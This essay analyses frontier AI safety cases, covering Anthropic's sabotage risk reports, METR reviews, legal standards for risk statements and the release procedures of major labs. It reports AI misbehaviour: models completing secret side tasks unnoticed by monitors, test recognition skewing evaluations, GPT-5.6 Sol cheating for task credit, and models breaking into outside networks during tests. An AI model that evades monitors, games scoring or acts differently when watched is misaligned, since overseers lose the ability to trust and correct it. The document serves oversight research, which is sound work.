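The closest published equivalents to a full safety case are Anthropic's reports on sabotage. A model commits sabotage when it misuses its access inside an organization in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by corrupting safety research or planting a flaw in important code. The first report was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company published with an internal review and a review by METR. It covered Claude Opus 4, although Anthropic's own rules did not yet require such an argument for that model.

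Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026. Anthropic had promised such reports to avoid relying on difficult judgments about whether a model had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The report rests on four claims, mostly about "coherent misaligned goals", which are harmful aims that a model would pursue consistently across many situations.

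| Claim | Main evidence | Weakness Anthropic admits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its current training methods are unlikely to produce such goals | Wide use of earlier models without warning signs; no training task scored above 18 out of 100 for encouraging power-seeking | The argument works only for a model similar to its predecessor |
| Its assessment found no sign of such goals | Simulated scenarios, study of the model's internals, monitoring of early use | Rare misbehavior could remain in situations nobody tested |
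| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them | It completed a secret side task unnoticed in 18% of attempts when its reasoning was monitored | The model may recognize tests; a second test of evasion gave results too poor to rely on |
| It can't easily carry out ambitious sabotage under existing safeguards | Weak performance without visible reasoning; none of 16 staff thought it could soon replace a junior researcher | It had outgrown most automated tests of research ability, and its distance from the threshold was unclear |

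Anthropic then describes eight pathways to catastrophe and considers what would prevent each. A model would have to misbehave very often to slow down safety research by doing slightly bad work everywhere, so the company relies mainly on evidence that the model is not inclined to do this. Monitoring is only a weak defense against it. Monitoring matters more for secret backdoors in code, where the model would need to act rarely but with great skill.

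This difference affects how reassuring the 18% figure is. Anthropic says that a model with a real hidden goal and similar skill would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 0.6%, which supports Anthropic's view for plans that need repeated success. A plan that needs only one success has an 18% chance. Anthropic expects such plans to be much harder than the side tasks in the test. That seems plausible, but the reassurance then depends on the company's judgment rather than the test.

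Anthropic also disclosed gaps in its safeguards. Its automatic monitor sampled at least 10% of prompts from most internal users of its coding tool, but it did not cover every internal use and had not been tested from start to finish. The company had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside customers. It concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy and agreed with that conclusion, but found several sub-claims weak without more analysis. It was most concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might have distorted the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehavior. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

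That last piece of evidence could not have supported the decision to release the model, because it did not exist yet. Quiet months after release are also poor evidence against rare failures, though they are good evidence against frequent ones. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of causing a catastrophe would go six months without one more than 99% of the time.

Two months later, in the update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic reorganized the argument around whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. It gave less weight to experience with earlier models, because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on its predecessor than previous releases had been. It found the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", although it considered this its best-aligned model so far. It also admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation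 and security that would be unacceptable for a more capable model.

A post on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, questioned how much weight the alignment assessment could bear. The argument requires that the assessment would probably have detected a misaligned model. According to the post, current assessments aren't critical, since a model at this capability level seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever their results. If that is right, the conclusion may be correct even though the assessment adds little support for it, and the same argument would fail for a stronger model.

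One premise has since come into doubt. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic said that it does not train models in ways that directly reward them for making their reasoning look a particular way. This matters because a model that learns to make its reasoning look good is harder to monitor. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the problems the company disclosed in August was that it had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". If that happened to a model covered by an earlier argument, the argument contained a false statement about the company's training.

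### Confirmation bias and paper safety

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent one would have caught the design flaws behind the fire. The people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved.

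Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage biased reasoning, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away anything else. She wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks that safety cases are bad for an AI company's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

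Anthropic's first claim about Opus 4.6 resembles the assumption behind the Nimrod case. In both, a history of few problems is a reason to expect safety. But Anthropic was more careful, because it said the argument could not cover all future models and relied on it less for a later model that was very different.

Defenders reply that a good safety case makes bias easier to see. Goemans and colleagues require writers to record how a claim could fail, and outsiders can attack a written argument much more easily than an unwritten one. In its review, for example, METR could accept the conclusion and still identify the weak sub-claims. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision, and say the remedy is to build the case from risk work done throughout development.

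These replies are reasonable, but the developer still chooses which doubts to record, and recording a doubt doesn't resolve it. Goemans and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a model, but they leave the solution to whoever writes the full case. There is also little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. This is weak support, since practitioners have a stake in the method.

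### The objection from established safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York support safety cases but think AI researchers use the name while leaving out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written about whether to deploy a finished model. The York group gives the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not only because test planes didn't crash.

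For AI, such decisions would include what to leave out of the training data. A company that removed detailed material on pathogens before training could argue that the model never learned the dangerous facts. If it waited until after training, it could argue only that its tests didn't find them or that its filters would catch them.

The group also found a flaw in the cyber template. The template supports its claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks with evidence about monitoring and emergency plans, but gives no argument connecting the two. That argument would have to be that the developer will notice a new attack and stop it before it does unacceptable harm. Writing it out would make clear that the evidence doesn't establish it, because an emergency plan shows that the developer can respond but is little evidence that it will respond in time.

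Defenders can reply that the template was a first attempt, deliberately limited to one kind of risk and one decision. It was also meant to make explicit an argument that developers were already making from test results, so some of its gaps come from that argument. Buhl and colleagues mention that in some industries developers write the case before they build the system and then update it. Anthropic's reports also include training decisions. For Mythos Preview, the company checked its training tasks beforehand for rewards that might encourage bad behavior, and admitted that the check had missed some.

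The York group's objection still applies to those reports, because Anthropic wrote them after training the models, when it could describe a training mistake but no longer avoid it. The July incidents happened in testing, which a case written only for release would not have covered.

The alternative that Feakins and colleagues propose is less developed. Their example, a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram covering deception and weapons, takes its evidence from published research rather than from a real model. They recommend the principle in British safety law that companies must reduce risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but they concede that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. No precaution would then be disproportionate, so a developer could not use the principle to decide when it had done enough.

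### Hazards that nobody has listed

A safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of. In an established industry, that list reflects decades of accidents. Frontier AI has a short history, and its models can do many things that their developers never planned. A board that sees an orderly diagram may still believe that every danger has been considered.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. It also warns that emerging practices in AI safety may undermine established risk management. The review cautions that where it lists few problems, researchers may not yet understand the area well enough to identify them, and this caution applies equally to safety cases.

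Goemans and colleagues agree that completeness is perhaps the central difficulty, and they claim several times, without evidence, that a list is complete. Anthropic says only that its pathways are "sufficiently representative". The Mythos Preview update lists six, and none describes a model breaking into an unrelated organization during a test, although the first such incident occurred in the same month. The omission suggests that Anthropic's picture of how its models might misbehave was incomplete. It doesn't refute the company's conclusion, because the pathways concern catastrophe and the break-ins did limited harm.

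The best reply is that every other method can also miss dangers that nobody foresaw. A checklist covers only the dangers its writers knew about, and a capability threshold covers only the abilities somebody chose to measure. A safety case at least has a place for the claim that its list of dangers is complete, and a reviewer can ask for evidence of that claim. It can also include preparations for surprises, such as wide safety margins, monitoring after release and a tested way to shut the model down, though these work only if somebody notices the surprise in time.

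## How well founded a stated belief must be

A safety case ends in a judgment, which developers often publish as an opinion, such as "we believe the risk is low". Readers can rarely test the opinion, but they can ask what facts and inquiry support it. The U.S. Supreme Court has explained how much support investors may expect such an opinion to have. California has its own test for what developers say about catastrophic risk.

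### When an honest opinion misleads

Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. When it sold shares in 2005, its registration statement said that it believed its dealings with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare over payments it had received from those manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued too. The funds did not claim that Omnicare had lied about its belief. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide under a new test.

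The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A statement of opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion or if the statement contains a false fact. In the Court's example, a chief executive says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. If the company has no such technology, her statement is false even if she believes the televisions have the highest resolution.

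An honest opinion can also mislead through what it leaves out. Investors expect an opinion in a formal filing to rest on a suitable inquiry and to fit what the company knows. A company may mislead them if it says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer, or after its lawyers advised the opposite. But it doesn't have to report every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer questioned it, the company can leave out the junior lawyer's objection, even if it later proves right.

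A company can protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion or by making clear how tentative the opinion is. Shareholders must identify a particular fact about the company's inquiry or knowledge whose omission made the opinion misleading. They cannot win by alleging only that the company did not disclose its reasons.

The Court added that the more specific an opinion is, the more investigation readers assume is behind it. A chief executive who says she believes she has 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse has presumably had someone count them. That is less clear if she says only that she believes she has enough to meet demand. By the same reasoning, saying that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in a thousand implies a calculation, while calling the chance "low" implies much less investigation. Companies therefore have a legal reason to prefer "low", although the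 number would be more useful.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the majority read too much into ordinary opinions. He argued that directors might base their belief that their company's conduct was lawful on experience or industry practice, and that courts applying the common law inferred that a speaker had a reasonable basis for an opinion only in special cases, such as a jeweler's opinion of a diamond. His objection has less force for AI, because a developer giving its opinion of its own unreleased model is much more like the jeweler than like a drug supplier giving its opinion of the law.

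*Omnicare* concerned a registration statement, so it applies most directly to Anthropic's prospectus. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit extended its reasoning to lawsuits under Rule 10b-5, which can cover public statements outside formal filings. Now that Anthropic's shares trade, shareholders might use that reasoning to challenge statements in a system card. They would still have to show what basis a reasonable investor would expect those statements to have, and the Supreme Court told judges to consider industry custom. Frontier AI has little settled custom, and Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus.

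### California's rule on misleading statements

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frontier framework. The prohibition does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

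A developer that honestly believes its model is safe, but has no good reason to, therefore falls outside the exception. Shareholders suing under *Omnicare* would have to identify a specific omitted fact, while California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, could argue more directly that nobody with the developer's information could reasonably have made the misleading claim. The rule covers statements made anywhere, including in interviews and social media posts, but only if they concern catastrophic risk as the act defines it. The act doesn't say whose understanding decides whether a statement is misleading.

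An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the exception among amendments that narrowed the bill. Another amendment cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misled the public would break the law but face no fine under it.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the rule gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Omnicare made nearly the same argument about opinions, and the Supreme Court replied that sellers have strong commercial reasons to keep talking. That reply is less convincing for AI, because few companies sell more by publishing a frank estimate of the deaths their product might cause.

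Still, a large developer can't stay entirely silent under SB 53, because it must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. The exception also protects an honest, reasonable warning that turns out to be wrong. The commenter's worry seems most justified for interviews and blog posts, where a company's lawyers can advise it to say nothing.

### Facts that matter to "we believe the risk is low"

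Suppose a large developer puts this sentence in its prospectus and its system card, referring to catastrophic risk from its latest model. The table shows, for each of several facts, what would probably follow if the developer left it out. The entries are judgments, and the text around the sentence could change any of them.

| Fact left out | Under *Omnicare* | Under SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody assessed the hazard | Misleading, because readers expect an inquiry | Probably unreasonable |
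| An important test gave a contrary result that staff could not explain | Probably misleading | Hard to defend as reasonable |
| Staff traced a contrary result to a broken test | Probably not misleading | Reasonable if the explanation is sound |
| Testers did not give the model tools that customers have | Misleading if the tools could change the result | Depends on how much the tools add |
| The head of safety considers this model's risk high | Probably misleading | Good faith is in doubt if managers knew |
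| One junior researcher disagrees with many senior colleagues | Usually not misleading | Usually reasonable |

Of these omissions, failing to mention untested conditions is probably the easiest to make by accident, because a missing test, unlike a contrary result, leaves no record unless someone notes it. The developer could avoid the problem by limiting its claim to "we believe the risk is low for users without these tools", which needs less support than the unqualified sentence.

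The weight of a dissent depends on who disagrees and about what. One of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that a contract carried a "heightened risk" under the anti-kickback laws, and the Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider that lawyer's status and expertise. For an AI model, it would also matter whether the dissenter had seen the test results. A researcher who thinks the monitor is failing and has read the transcripts deserves more attention than a famous colleague who hasn't read them.

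SB 53 makes it harder for directors to claim they were unaware of a dissent. A large developer must give employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report serious danger or a breach of the act. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees can also go to the authorities over materially false statements about a company's framework. A board that approves "we believe the risk is low" after reading a contrary report has the kind of knowledge that mattered in *Omnicare*. But a reported danger must be "specific and substantial", so an ordinary disagreement about how to interpret a test may never reach the board.

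### What Anthropic's staff said in September

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's comments and put the risk that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising highly capable models, said in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, but he gave no figure.

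Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low. His concern was superintelligence, which he thought might arise when AI systems help build more capable successors. So he can agree with Anthropic's "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5 and still expect much greater danger later. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 1% a year. If the risk were only 0.1% a year for the first three years, it would have to average about 1.5% a year over the other seven. His figure is therefore relevant to any claim that Anthropic's safeguards will keep up with its models.

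The prospectus says that people inside the company share the concern about existential risk, which investors might take to mean a few worried employees. Nolan reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. A court might well find that investors already had the information, because he and Hubinger spoke publicly. Even so, the wording in the prospectus is too weak for a view that the chief executive shares.

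These percentages are judgments by well-informed people, not measurements. Anthropic probably attracts researchers who already worry about AI, which would raise its employees' estimates, but their pay and shares give them reasons to play down the danger. A few public statements also don't show how common the view is. Anthropic has surveyed employees about a model's research ability. It could also survey its safety staff anonymously about risk, asking separately about the current model and the next decade, and publish the spread of answers.

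The company told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That may well be true, but it only compares the company with its competitors, so it does not answer Coxon's complaint that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

### How much a clean test record proves

If a model has 300 independent chances to do something dangerous and never does, testers can report with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. A model that failed 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 trials without a failure, since 0.99^300 is about 0.049. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the upper bound.

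A test of 300 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over a million uses, though the true number could be zero. To rule out a rate above one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If the testers ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model always did the same thing in a given scenario, they had only 30 independent trials. The upper bound would be nearly 10%, or about 95,000 failures in a million uses. Large totals can hide this problem. The six bad runs in Anthropic's July review were not independent, since all of them depended on a network that should have been closed. The average rate across all the runs is therefore of little use for predicting what a model will do the next time somebody leaves a network open.

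Uncertainty also builds up inside an argument. If a conclusion needs three sub-claims to be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each, the developer can guarantee only 85% confidence in the conclusion. This is the worst case, where no two sub-claims are ever false together and their 5% chances of error add up to 15%. If the errors are independent, confidence is slightly higher, at 85.7%. It reaches 95% only if the three sub-claims are always true or false together.

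If a conclusion requires eight claims to be true and each is held with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence in the conclusion falls to 60%. This calculation doesn't carry over directly to Anthropic's August Risk Report, which rests on eight main claims, because some of those claims back each other up. For example, if a model is unlikely to be misaligned and safeguards would probably stop it anyway, a catastrophe requires both protections to fail. Two defenses that each stop 90% of attempts would together stop 99% if they failed independently, but only 90% if the same weakness defeated both. Readers therefore need to know which claims must all be true and which describe separate protections.

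A further problem with very small risk estimates is that the argument behind them may be wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, but there is a 5% chance that its argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 51 in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possible mistake, so further work on the original calculation would hardly reduce it.

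*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Assurance 2.0 to try to measure this kind of doubt in an argument that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. The researchers found it difficult to put a number on their confidence, though trying to do so could improve the safety case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they used language models instead of experts in a Delphi panel, whose members give estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise. They also proposed ways to decide which doubts to investigate first and to report confidence to executives.

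Ranking the doubts looks like the most useful of these proposals, because a developer about to release a model has time to investigate only some of its doubts. The panel of language models is less convincing. Models trained on much the same text may agree because of that shared training rather than because they are right, so their estimate could be reproducible but wrong.

### Models that recognize tests

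All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that misbehavior increased in some cases when it suppressed patterns inside the model associated with recognizing a test. This suggests that recognizing the test had been reducing the misbehavior.

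If the model in the earlier example recognized 240 of its 300 trials as tests, and behaved well in them for that reason, only the other 60 are evidence about real use. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1% to about 5%, or 50,000 failures in a million uses. In practice, testers rarely know how many trials to subtract. They can count the transcripts in which a model writes that it is being tested, but it may also recognize a test without mentioning it.

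Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the July break-ins, the models that misbehaved after identifying the simulation might not have done so on a real network. A developer that discounts good behavior in recognized tests should also discount bad behavior, unless it has a reason to treat them differently. Safety can be such a reason, as long as the developer says it is being cautious and doesn't present the discount as a finding.

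### Weak attempts and partial reviewers

Incomplete elicitation creates a different error. If testers use poor prompts or withhold useful tools, more trials measure the model's performance under those conditions more precisely but don't show what it can do with better ones. A model that fails three hundred times with a basic prompt may still succeed regularly for a patient attacker who has written better software around it. A developer that reports "the model cannot do this" is making a claim about what an attacker's best effort could achieve, so it needs evidence from tests that come close to that effort.

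Developers also increasingly use their own models to check their work. When Anthropic used Claude to look for further break-ins, the search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring but not very strong evidence that Claude reliably recognizes them. A reviewer with a 47% chance of recognizing each incident would find all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also have been unusually easy to recognize, since somebody had already found them. Anthropic could measure Claude's reliability better by planting several hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it caught.

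When a model reviews its developer's argument, people can check any error it reports. Its approval is much weaker evidence, because it may have the same blind spots as the model under review.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one choice by the testers. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol often cheated, trying to get credit for tasks without doing them as intended. According to R&D World, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

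| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure fits the purpose of the task, but the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding those attempts avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the result. The interval then runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success probably exaggerates the model's skill at the intended tasks, though finding a way around a scoring system can take skill too.

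METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It instead based its view of Sol's abilities on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. Someone who quoted only "11.3 hours" would badly mislead people, even though the figure is a real result from a careful evaluator.

Two weeks later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's results don't contradict this, because the time horizon covers software tasks and the threshold concerns a model's effect on AI research. But OpenAI stated its finding as fact, without "we believe", on a subject where an outside evaluator could not settle on a number within a factor of 20. The finding was a judgment, so it would have been more accurate to write "We do not believe that any of them reach it" and then give the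 evidence that mattered most.

### Anthropic's finding on research speed

Anthropic's finding that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in its pace of development is at least as hard to establish. Nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI, so it has to estimate that speed. Judging whether a doubling is sustained also takes months of data, and Anthropic warns that its indicators may lag.

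A simple model with invented numbers shows how much such a finding can depend on the estimated speedup. Suppose AI speeds up tasks that used to take 60% of research time, while the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. If AI makes those tasks four times as fast, research overall goes 1.8 times as fast, which is less than double. If it makes them six times as fast, research goes exactly twice as fast. Employees asked how much AI helps them could easily confuse a fourfold speedup with a sixfold one.

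"No sustained doubling" also covers both a 10% speedup and a 90% one. About six weeks after publishing the finding, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Both statements could be accurate, but someone who had read only the first might have thought the threshold was much further away. If Anthropic's estimates were already close to it in September, *Omnicare* suggests that a careful company should mention facts like that. Publishing the estimate with a range would have avoided the problem.

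### "Ruled out", "no evidence" and "cannot rule out"

Developers use three phrases that sound similar but make quite different commitments.

| Statement | What it commits the speaker to | What would show it was unfounded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We have ruled it out" | The search would almost certainly have found the hazard | One real case, or a serious gap in the search |
| "We found no evidence of it" | Somebody looked, using a method suited to the hazard | Nobody looked properly, or somebody left out what they found |
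| "We cannot rule it out" | The hazard is a real possibility that the evidence doesn't settle | The company already knew the answer |

The value of "we found no evidence" depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if one existed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous tendency. If a search that would detect it half the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 5.3%. If a search that would detect it 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 1.1%. A company that reports a search that found nothing should therefore report how well the same search found problems that researchers had planted.

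Anthropic made this middle kind of statement when it said its July log review had found no sign of models trying to evade oversight. Press reports and summaries can easily turn that into "the models did not try to evade oversight", which needs much stronger evidence. Three hundred clean trials might justify the first statement about a common behavior, but they are far too few to justify the second about a rare behavior that could cause a catastrophe.

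"We cannot rule it out" is the easiest claim to defend and can be the least informative, since it fits a probability of 1% as well as one of 60%. If a company says this and changes nothing, readers learn only that it is uncertain. The admission matters when stronger safeguards come with it, as they did when OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model, and when Anthropic assumed that Claude Opus 5.5 could help with known biological weapons.

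The phrase "we cannot rule it out" can mislead if a company's own tests have already shown that its model has the dangerous ability, because it presents a known fact as a doubt. This is like warning investors that a leak could happen when it already has. Readers can reasonably ask which test result left the question open.

### Whether the people who decide must understand the case

A chief executive who approves a release usually hasn't read the transcripts, and company law allows this. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors have broad protection when they rely in good faith on employees or outside experts acting within their competence. The rules for a prospectus are stricter. Under Section 11, directors can rely most on passages by a named expert, such as an auditor, who has consented in writing to that use. They must have reasonably investigated the rest, including any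 risk judgment by the company's own staff, and have reasonable grounds to believe it.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that approval should require more than trust. They write that a good safety case used to be evidence that the people who produced it understood the system. Haste and AI-written documents have weakened that evidence, because a model can produce a coherent argument that nobody at the company has thought through.

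Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a personal statement claiming to understand well enough the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. For each, the decision-maker states whether they can explain and defend it themselves or are relying on somebody else. They may rely on others but must say why that trust is justified. Barrett and colleagues call such reliance "warranted deference".

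The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. It is acceptable for an executive not to know how a test works if they need only its result. If the release depends on an assumption that the executive only half understands, they should resolve the gap, find a good reason to trust someone else's judgment, or postpone the decision. Reviewers are also told to look for cases that seem coherent because somebody left out awkward facts or "smoothed away" expert dissent.

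Some of the proposed tests are demanding. A decision-maker might have to defend the case without help from an AI, or find the flaw in a plausible but faulty argument that an AI has written. No decision-maker has yet taken these tests of understanding. The researchers did try the overall method on a fictional robot maker that wanted an AI agent to write code for machines working alongside people. They report that the exercise changed the system and the decision as well as the safety argument. But they played the roles themselves, so the trial is weak evidence of how a busy executive facing a launch date would respond.

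Executives who approve releases have good reason to defer to specialists. A week of reading won't make an executive a better judge of a model's internals than the people who study them, and learning a little may make the executive overconfident. Aircraft and medicines are safe partly because specialists do work that no single manager could repeat. If every approver had to understand every test, companies would either release almost nothing or falsely claim that their approvers understood everything.

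An executive's deference to specialists is well founded only if someone at the end of the chain understands the evidence. The executive trusts the head of safety, who trusts an analyst, who may have trusted Claude's summary of the transcripts. Each step can look reasonable even if no person has examined the point on which the decision depends. The specialists also work for the company, and some of them may disagree. An executive who hears only the agreed conclusion has deferred to whoever settled the disagreement, probably without knowing there was one.

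The sensible requirement falls between these positions. Decision-makers can leave the details of a test to their staff, but they should be able to say which claims the release depends on, what result would have changed their minds, and which well-informed colleagues disagree. An executive who can't do this may sincerely believe the risk is low but has little basis for telling anyone else so.

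## How the argument decides whether a model is trained or released

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a procedure for turning a safety argument into a decision. Something triggers a review, staff report what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and someone senior decides whether to go ahead and on what conditions. OpenAI's decisions on two Astra models in 2026 show how much a safety argument can affect the outcome.

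### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for a review when a new or changed deployment could plausibly cross a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards don't cover. These deployments include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, a much more capable agent that only OpenAI's staff will use, and a major change to an old model, such as letting customers train it further.

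OpenAI staff first choose the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold, then run automated tests. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. The group doesn't have to follow the scores and makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

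If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. In it, they list the ways severe harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, say how well it works and assess the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions. It tries to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. None of these options is to refuse release outright, so the procedure leans towards finding terms on which a release can go ahead.

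OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. The board can reverse that decision, a power it has had since the framework's first version in 2023, as a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore reported at the time. OpenAI must keep a record of the reports, the group's decision and its reasons, and employees may ask for a summary. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope of the testing, the results and the reasoning behind the decision, with redactions.

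OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind tests its models for what it calls critical capability levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 LessWrong post, quotes the rule on who approves the plan: governance bodies "such as" two of the lab's safety councils "and/or" a Google compliance council. The wording does not specify which of them must agree. Before publicly launching a model that has reached a critical level, the company also reviews a safety case. It must show that the company has reduced the risk to "manageable levels", as quoted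 on the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency.

Anthropic used to decide one capability threshold at a time. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff had to show that a model remained below each threshold or that the matching safeguards were in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, and the riskiest cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose most of the board's members.

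Version 3 moved the main argument into the periodic Risk Report. When Anthropic releases a model between two reports, the release may therefore depend on an argument it has already published, as happened with Claude Opus 5.5.

### What counts as acceptable

None of the three companies commits to a maximum probability of disaster. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework it wrote for regulators in California and Europe sets a lower threshold of about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would count as severe only under the framework for regulators, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address smaller harms.

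Anthropic's policy calls for an argument about absolute risk, but a worse rating doesn't by itself stop a release. The company released Opus 5.5 with a worse misalignment rating than Opus 5.

All three companies also let competitors' behavior affect what they do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

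This reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. If a competitor already sells a model that helps attackers just as much, releasing a second one adds little to what attackers can do. But if each of two models independently has a 1% yearly chance of escaping control, running both nearly doubles the chance of an escape, to nearly 2%.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

All three frontier policies in METR's first comparison set conditions for halting development if safeguards were not good enough. In the best known of them, Anthropic promised from 2023 to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. Version 3 of the policy removed that promise. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

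The case for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. The world then gets the same dangerous model a few months later, built with fewer precautions. A company will also probably break a promise if keeping it would do harm.

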